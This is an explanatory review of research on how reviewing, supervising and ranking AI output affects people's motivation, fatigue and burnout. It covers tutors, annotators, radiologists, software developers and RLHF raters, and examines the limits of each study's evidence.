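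Tutors' most persistent complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback made any difference. Seven raised it in the first workshop and all eight in the second. The rise in mastery is consistent with this complaint, because the mastery questions cover feedback and goals, not effects on the assistant.

Tutors enjoyed giving feedback when they expected it to have an effect. One described correcting the assistant's misbehaviour as "a dopamine hit". After the assistant's instructions changed, tutors were clearer about the purpose of the task, which they saw as improving the assistant for future students. They also thought the repetition would be easier to bear if their feedback had more influence.

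This is fairly good evidence that visible impact made the task feel more meaningful to these tutors. It is weaker evidence about job satisfaction, which the questionnaires didn't measure. Faas and colleagues cite earlier research in which unmet psychological needs harmed satisfaction and performance in the long run, but they didn't test this link.

They argue that a better interface can't solve the problem if the feedback really does have little effect. The lecturer or the university would have to act on the feedback regularly and tell tutors what had changed. By contrast, reviewers who approve or block each output before release see the result of their decision at once.

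However, a reviewer who carefully reads a good conversation and changes nothing has done the job properly but has no visible impact to show for it. As an AI improves, the satisfaction of correcting it will become rarer, just as the financial reward for checking does in Yin and colleagues' model. Reviewers who want to see an effect may also start objecting to outputs that are fine. Employers who know which outputs were correct could tell reviewers about the ones they rightly accepted as well as the errors they caught.

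Some tutors also found meaning in learning from the assistant's answers and from students' questions. Faas and colleagues are wary of encouraging this, because a reviewer who learns a subject from the AI may come to judge the AI by its own standards and stop noticing its mistakes.

The tutors also disagreed about what the assistant should do. One realised that they had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. They asked for common guidance, partly for fairness. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave, because otherwise each reviewer decides alone. Without such a standard, there is no agreed definition of an error, so nobody can count how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught.

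### Experiments on motivation

Larger experiments can isolate causes that the tutor study couldn't. In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people supervised simulated delivery drones. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a low battery, and had to choose an action that would prevent a crash. The screen always showed six actions, but for some groups an AI greyed out two, four or five of the wrong ones.

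People with only one action left made better decisions because they had little opportunity to choose wrongly. They also felt less autonomous and found the task less meaningful, and both effects grew during the session. A change to the work can therefore improve performance while making the experience worse. Among people who had a real choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. The experiment didn't randomise that feeling, so they may have felt more autonomous because they understood the situations better.

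The researchers also asked whether participants' satisfaction with the task was related to their accuracy in choosing the right manoeuvre. This is close to asking whether satisfied overseers perform better, but the AI's recommendations always included the right action, so participants had no AI errors to catch.

According to *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, giving people a passive role in the early stages of creative writing can reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the work. These losses may be greater for writers who were better to begin with.

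#### Going back to work without AI

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the largest set of experiments on motivation, reported in *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. Across four online experiments, 3,562 people did ordinary professional tasks such as writing emails, brainstorming and drafting performance reviews. Some used generative AI for one task and then did a different one alone. Others did both tasks without help (Fortune, 2025).

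People produced better work with the AI, but the improvement didn't carry over to the task they did alone. When they moved to that task, their intrinsic motivation fell by an average of 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to the team's account in *Research*, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership. People who had worked without AI throughout showed little change. The team thinks AI takes over the most demanding parts of a task, which are often the most rewarding, and leaves people feeling less connected to the work.

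Moving to solo work made people feel more in control, but they were also less motivated and more bored. This doesn't fit the idea that being in control motivates people. The tutors, too, were bored despite having plenty of freedom.

Participants in Wu and colleagues' study used AI to produce their own work, and nobody assigned them to find its mistakes. Their motivation fell when they started a task without AI, so the result doesn't show how people feel while checking AI output. A full-time reviewer might never make that switch, but the tutors did whenever they went from reviewing conversations to teaching. They saw helping students as the meaningful part of their job, and the same effect would have made teaching less appealing. The tutor study didn't look for this.

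#### Supervising compared with taking part

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, describe an experiment on job satisfaction that Sadeghian and colleagues published in 2024. Participants found a job with AI more satisfying when they kept considerable autonomy and remained accountable for what they did. Seeing the AI as a teammate made the job more meaningful, while seeing it as a superior made the job less meaningful. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, summarise the same experiment as showing that active involvement in decisions is more meaningful than supervising or monitoring an automated system.

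The participants were judging imaginary jobs, which limits how discouraging this result is for oversight. People who expect monitoring to be dull may not know how it feels after twelve weeks. The participants also had no real outputs to check, so the experiment can't show whether people in the less satisfying job would have missed more errors.

Employers who let AI handle all the easy cases would leave reviewers with the interesting ones, but might also deprive them of breaks. Ghosh and colleagues cite Waardenburg's research on a customer service department that did something similar. Employees found more meaning in giving emotional support, but they missed the simple requests that had given them a break. The tutors suggested grouping similar conversations so that they could comment on them together, which might reduce repetition without leaving only difficult cases.

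In their own experiment, Nikolova and colleagues asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate three slogans for a campaign about drinking more water. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told a random half that an AI had written them and the rest that a human professional had. At the end, participants could suggest their own slogan.

The AI label made the task seem less meaningful by 0.07 standard deviations, a very small effect. It also made people 3.4 percentage points less likely to offer a slogan (about 13% in relative terms), and Dutch participants accounted for most of this drop. Nikolova and colleagues treat it as a fall in voluntary effort.

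A rough calculation suggests that the loss of meaning was probably too small to explain most of the loss of effort, although measurement error could have hidden part of the loss of meaning. About 26% of people offered a slogan overall (3.4 ÷ 0.131), so a fall of 3.4 points is about 0.08 standard deviations. If one standard deviation more meaning raised effort by 0.3 standard deviations, the 0.07 fall in meaning would reduce effort by about 0.02 (0.07 × 0.3), or roughly a quarter of the total. To explain all of it, effort would have to rise by more than a full standard deviation for each standard deviation of meaning, which is implausible. People may instead have thought that an AI didn't need their help, or that the campaign didn't need another slogan.

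Offering a slogan is also different from checking one carefully. None of the slogans was right or wrong, so this experiment couldn't measure missed errors either.

These studies were all short, and early reactions may not last. Nikolova and colleagues cite an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect had disappeared two weeks later. The tutors used their new interface for about three weeks, so some of their enthusiasm could have faded too.

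### An exit survey of annotators

People can do repetitive work with AI output without becoming unhappy. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) employed 15 annotators to compare pairs of AI answers in seven languages. For each pair, annotators said which answer was more relevant, natural, truthful and safe, and which was better overall, and justified each choice in two or three sentences. Each pair took about 12 minutes, and pay averaged $25 an hour. Eleven annotators then answered a voluntary satisfaction survey.

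| Statement | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task was enjoyable and engaging | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| The task was repetitive | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| The pay was fair | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Overall, I'm glad I did the task | 11 | 0 | 0 |

All six annotators who found their task repetitive also enjoyed it, so a manager can't assume that reviewers who call a task repetitive dislike it. The tutors disliked theirs, perhaps because it took time from the teaching they had signed up for. The annotators had been hired specifically for their task. They had five training examples and clear instructions, and a lead annotator gave them feedback throughout. They could also reject a pair they didn't feel confident judging. Any of these differences might matter, but comparing two such small groups can't show which ones do.

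The survey is less conclusive about the whole team because four of the 15 people didn't answer. If all four disliked the task, only 11 of 15 (73%) enjoyed it. The share who found it repetitive could be from 40% to 67%, and the share who thought the pay was fair from 53% to 80%. People who enjoy a job may be more willing to answer questions about it, and those who hope for more work from the same company may be reluctant to criticise it.

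The survey couldn't show whether satisfaction improved the annotations, even if every answer was complete and honest. Mikhailov and colleagues report percentages for the group and don't match each person's enjoyment to the quality of their work. Nobody in the survey was dissatisfied, so there would have been no unhappy annotators for comparison. Everyone also worked under broadly the same arrangements, so the survey can't separate the effect of the pay from that of the training or the task.

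### The missing link to errors caught

None of these studies tested whether more satisfied reviewers caught more of an AI's errors. The tutor study most resembled ordinary oversight, but the researchers recorded how tutors felt about the work, not which of the assistant's mistakes they missed.

Adding a count of missed errors would not have been enough to show whether satisfaction was related to performance. With eight people, a correlation between the two has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, and the average in ordinary jobs is 0.18. Researchers could learn more from a small group by measuring each tutor every week and checking whether they missed more errors when they were less satisfied, as Bellet and colleagues did with sales. But a tutor who reads five conversations a week reads only 60 in twelve weeks. If one in ten contained a serious mistake, each tutor would see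 about six, too few to compare their performance between weeks.

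## What surveys show about fatigue from supervising AI

Surveys can reach far more people than the eight tutors who reviewed a university's AI assistant, but they usually rely on respondents' own accounts of how they feel and how well they work. Researchers at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and the University of California, Riverside, ran the best-known survey on this subject, which is about "AI brain fry". They questioned 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies in January 2026 and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* that March.

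### The "brain fry" survey

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of the people who used AI said they had experienced brain fry, which the researchers define as mental fatigue from excessive use or oversight of AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". They answered a yes-or-no question about whether it had ever happened to them, so the 14% doesn't measure how many are exhausted in a typical week.

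The question also combines using AI with overseeing it. The researchers quote a finance director who had gone back and forth with an AI, reframing ideas and synthesising data, until they couldn't tell whether the result made sense. Producing their own work with AI had worn the director out, and a full-time reviewer's experience may differ.

The researchers also looked at oversight more directly by asking people how closely they had to monitor their AI tools, then comparing those with high and low monitoring demands. The table gives the main results as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI ‘Brain Fry,’ Report Finds* and ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*.

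| Workers who | Compared with other workers |
|---|---|
| Had high oversight demands | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Reported brain fry | 33% more decision fatigue, scores 11% higher for minor mistakes and 39% higher for major ones |
| Reported brain fry | 34% intended to quit, compared with 25% |
| Used AI to replace routine work | 15% less burnout, but no less mental fatigue |
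| Had managers who took time to answer questions about AI | 15% less mental fatigue |
| Thought their employer expected more work because of AI | 12% more mental fatigue |
| Thought their employer valued work-life balance | 28% less mental fatigue |

Most of these percentages compare questionnaire scores, so a 39% higher score for major mistakes doesn't mean 39% more mistakes. Suppose people rate how often they make major mistakes from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), and the two groups average 2.00 and 2.78. The second average is 39% higher. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would change the averages to 1.00 and 1.78, making the second 78% higher.

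The figures on quitting are easier to interpret. If all 1,488 people used AI, about 208 reported brain fry, and the 95% confidence interval for the 9-point gap runs from roughly 2 to 16 points. The interval would be wider if some people didn't use AI.

Brain fry was most common in marketing (25.9%) and least common in legal and compliance work (5.6%), according to HRD's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*. The survey covered 12 occupations, so the average group had at most 124 people. In a group of that size, the confidence interval for marketing's rate would be about 19% to 34%. Marketing and legal staff probably differ, but the survey is too small to rank occupations with similar rates, such as human resources (19.3%) and engineering (17.8%).

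Employers' attitudes to work-life balance were more strongly associated with mental fatigue than oversight was (28% compared with 12%). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on where the researchers drew the line between groups. Still, the checking itself may not be the main reason reviewers are tired.

### What one survey can't establish

High oversight may well cause fatigue, but the same survey result could appear even if it didn't. Tired people may find the same amount of checking more demanding and so report that their tools need more oversight. People having a bad month may also answer every question more negatively, which would make fatigue, overload and mistakes seem more closely related than they are.

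Demanding jobs may also involve more oversight. In an invented example, 100 people have demanding jobs and 100 have ordinary ones. Oversight has no effect on fatigue, which averages 3.0 in the demanding jobs and 2.5 in the ordinary ones.

| | High oversight | Low oversight |
|---|---|---|
| People in demanding jobs (fatigue 3.0) | 80 | 20 |
| People in ordinary jobs (fatigue 2.5) | 20 | 80 |
| Average fatigue | 2.9 | 2.6 |

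The high-oversight group is about 12% more fatigued (2.9 ÷ 2.6), the same difference that the researchers found. This group may already have had more demanding jobs, which could explain the difference. An analyst could test this by comparing people in similar jobs, but would need good measures of how demanding the jobs were before AI arrived. Julie Bedard, a BCG partner and one of the researchers, told Axios that they did the study partly because they saw "brain fry" in people known as high performers. These people may take on more work of every kind, which is some reason to suspect this explanation.

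A study that follows the same people over time can at least show what came first. *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an eight-month study of a 200-person US technology firm by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. They found that AI tools could increase employees' workloads, which led to more burnout. A study of one firm can't show how common this is, and the employees were using AI for their own work, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of checking AI output.

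The brain-fry survey also can't establish how many mistakes people made, because people can report only the mistakes they know about. Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why* describes minor mistakes as easy to correct and major ones as affecting safety, outcomes or significant decisions. A conscientious worker who rechecks everything may find more of their own mistakes, and feel more tired, than a careless colleague who makes twice as many. The survey also covered mistakes in people's own work, not AI errors they had accepted. The professional testers in Anthropic's coding study accepted more dangerous commands later in their sessions, but nobody asked whether those who missed the commands felt tired.

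BCG advises companies on adopting AI, and the study's recommendations, such as redesigning jobs and training staff, are services that consultancies sell. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but researchers without a commercial interest should repeat the survey before employers rely on it. The financial claims deserve more caution. To suggest that brain fry could cost companies millions of dollars, the researchers cited a 2018 report by the research firm Gartner, which put the cost of poor decisions at $150 million a year for a company with $5 billion in revenue. That estimate is older than the AI tools in the survey, and nobody has measured how much brain fry adds to such costs. Bedard called the findings an "early warning sign" in an interview for CBS News' *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*

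### Fatigue, burnout and dissatisfaction

Acute mental fatigue comes from demanding more attention and working memory than a person has, and the finance director had recovered from it by the next day. Burnout develops over a longer period. *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026) cites the World Health Organization's definition of burnout as a syndrome resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed. It involves exhaustion, cynicism about the job and a feeling of being less effective. A person can be dissatisfied with a job without being tired.

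The three often occur together, but a change at work can affect one and not the others. In the brain-fry survey, people who gave routine work to AI had lower burnout scores but were no less mentally fatigued. The researchers suggest that getting rid of dull tasks leaves time for more engaging ones, which helps people emotionally but doesn't rest their attention. The result is only a correlation, but it is consistent with burnout and mental fatigue being distinct. The university tutors, by contrast, found their reviewing load manageable but the task dull.

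An employer who measured only one of these could easily misjudge a change. For instance, if AI took over the simple cases, reviewers' burnout might fall even as they became more tired by the end of each day, and a satisfaction questionnaire might not show this.

Intention to quit is also an imperfect measure of dissatisfaction, because people leave jobs they like for better pay and stay in jobs they dislike when they have no alternative. The published accounts of the brain-fry survey give no overall rating of job satisfaction, and the 34% who intended to quit can't be used as a substitute.

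### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,726 radiologists at hospitals throughout China, 89% of those invited. The radiologists completed the 22-item Maslach Burnout Inventory, an established burnout scale, between May and October 2023.

The review *Incidence and factors associated with burnout in radiologists* describes how the inventory works. People rate how often they have certain feelings about work, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Nine items measure emotional exhaustion (maximum score 54), and five measure depersonalisation, a detached or callous attitude to the people one serves (maximum score 30). The remaining eight measure a sense of accomplishment. Liu and colleagues counted radiologists as burnt out if they scored at least 27 for exhaustion or at least 10 for depersonalisation.

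The table compares radiologists who regularly or consistently used AI to interpret images with those who used it infrequently or never, before any statistical adjustment.

| | Regular AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Burnt out | 42.9% | 37.3% |
| High emotional exhaustion | 37.8% | 31.6% |
| High depersonalisation | 18.1% | 18.0% |
| Felt that their opinions counted | 59.7% | 52.3% |
| Found their work meaningful | 66.6% | 62.8% |
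| Felt supported by their organisation | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Images interpreted per day (median) | 131 | 100 |

The AI users were more exhausted, but they also viewed their work more positively and found it more meaningful. The last three percentages come from an employee engagement questionnaire, so they don't directly measure job satisfaction. Parikh and Lexa cite research in which burnt-out physicians tended to be less satisfied. Both findings can be true, because the exhausted radiologists within each group may well have been the less happy ones.

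The AI users also worked longer hours and were much more likely to work in large tertiary hospitals, either of which might explain their exhaustion. Liu and colleagues therefore weighted the answers to make the two groups similar in workload, income, type of hospital and other respects. The gap in burnout shrank from 5.6 percentage points to 2.3 (40.9% of AI users compared with 38.6% of non-users), so the differences they adjusted for explained more than half of it. Unmeasured differences, such as the quality of a department's leadership, might explain some of the rest.

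The paper's main result is an odds ratio of 1.20 for burnout. The weighted percentages imply a relative increase in risk of about 6% (40.9 ÷ 38.6), not the 20% that readers could mistakenly infer from the odds ratio.

The weighting also creates a problem for studying satisfaction, because Liu and colleagues used it to make the groups similar in how meaningful and well supported they found their work. After weighting, the two groups' answers to those questions were almost identical only because the method was designed to make them match. If AI affects burnout partly by changing how people feel about their work, this adjustment would remove that part of the effect. Estimating it would require a mediation analysis.

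Burnout was more common among radiologists who used AI more often. Compared with those who rarely or never used it, regular users had 17% higher odds of burnout and consistent users had 39% higher odds. AI may have caused the burnout, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that overworked radiologists may instead have turned to AI for help. The association was stronger among radiologists with low acceptance of AI, judged by their knowledge, confidence, attitude and motivation to learn about it. Training might help them, but their poor opinion of AI might also be another symptom of exhaustion.

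Parikh and Lexa report that another Chinese study, by Fang and colleagues, found the opposite, with less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. They suggest that the radiologists in the two studies may have differed in how long they had used AI. Radiologists might adapt after a difficult start, but those who adapt badly might also leave or stop using AI, so that only those who cope well remain long-term users. Following the same radiologists from the day they first receive an AI tool would separate these explanations. Parikh and Lexa conclude that the evidence on AI and burnout in radiology is limited and inconclusive.

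They also describe features of the work that could make checking AI stressful. Some radiologists who disagree with an AI's false alarm now write an explanation in their report, which slows them down. People may also blame a radiologist more for missing an abnormality if the AI had detected it. This gives radiologists an incentive to agree with the AI's alarms even when they think the AI is wrong. Neither burnout study recorded how often radiologists accepted the AI's errors, so neither can show whether burnt-out radiologists were worse at checking it.

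### Perceived and measured productivity

Workers in the brain-fry survey said their productivity rose with a second and third AI tool and fell with a fourth. Their reports may be accurate, but people can misjudge how much AI helps them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, showed this in an experiment with software developers, which is now often cited as a warning about self-reports.

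*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI for each task. Developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Developers did each task only once, so they couldn't compare how long it took with and without AI.

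The slowdown finding is now out of date, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet and AI coding tools have improved a great deal since. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026).

| Developers | Measured change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
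| Original experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the later figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

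Despite its doubts about self-reports, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. This may be because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important. Employers who survey reviewers should also ask about speed and value separately.

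METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. They knew about the earlier experiment, which may have made their estimates more accurate or too cautious. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. The researchers could examine the public work of two of them, and judged that both had overstated the gain. The sample was also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The survey shows that many technical workers believe they are much more productive, and given how far AI has advanced, many of them surely are. How far they overestimate the gain is unknown, because researchers can't simply subtract the 2025 gap from answers about newer tools.

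Reports of fatigue still have value because people can usually tell whether they feel tired, even if they are wrong about why. The brain-fry survey is therefore better evidence of how workers feel than of their mistakes or productivity.

Company records can show more directly whether AI increases the work of checking. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used software development data from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding agents increased code submissions by 23%, but the increase in finished work was small and not statistically significant. The researchers attribute this to a bottleneck in code review. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, the average time to review and merge a submission rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, reviewers' comments per submission rose by 35%, and the proportion of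 employees doing reviews by 14%.

If the number of employees stayed the same, each reviewer handled about 8% more submissions (1.23 ÷ 1.14) and made about 46% more comments (1.23 × 1.35 ÷ 1.14). The second figure overstates the extra effort if AI tools wrote some of the comments. The longer review times also include days when submissions were waiting in a queue. The records support the complaint that AI creates more checking, but they don't measure how tired the reviewers were or how many defects they missed.

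### People who rank AI answers

Much less is known about people who rank AI answers for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and a developer uses these choices to train a model. If raters choose differently when they are tired or distressed, their condition could affect what the model learns, along with the quality of the answers.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) set out this hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but have no data from raters. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers repeatedly see violent or abusive material. Some of those workers may also rank answers, and some ranking tasks involve prompts about self-harm or abuse, but direct evidence about people who rank answers is limited.

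Their model shows why collecting more rankings might not solve the problem. Let p₀ be the share of raters who would normally prefer one answer to another, f the fraction of rankings that people make under strain, and δ the change in preference that strain causes. Then

Observed preference = p₀ + f × δ

Suppose raters normally split evenly between two answers, 20% of rankings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer the warmer answer. The observed preference for that answer is then 50% + 0.2 × 15 points = 53%, and collecting more rankings would not remove the bias. If strain only made people choose more randomly between evenly matched answers, the extra errors would average out.

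Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to measure. If raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the sample loses precision by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9. A thousand raters then provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose these numbers for illustration, and nobody has measured the actual values.

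They predict that raters under strain will favour answers that validate people's feelings immediately and without conditions. Researchers could look for this style in public models, but they couldn't tell whether it came from strained raters or from a company that wanted its model to sound warm. A more direct test requires records of who ranked what and when, which developers generally keep private.

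Developers could test for fatigue with a small change to their ordinary work. They could randomize whether each pair of answers appears early or late in a rater's session and ask raters how tired they are at both points. If raters consistently preferred different answers late in the session, developers would know that time on the task affects the training data, even without knowing which answers were right.
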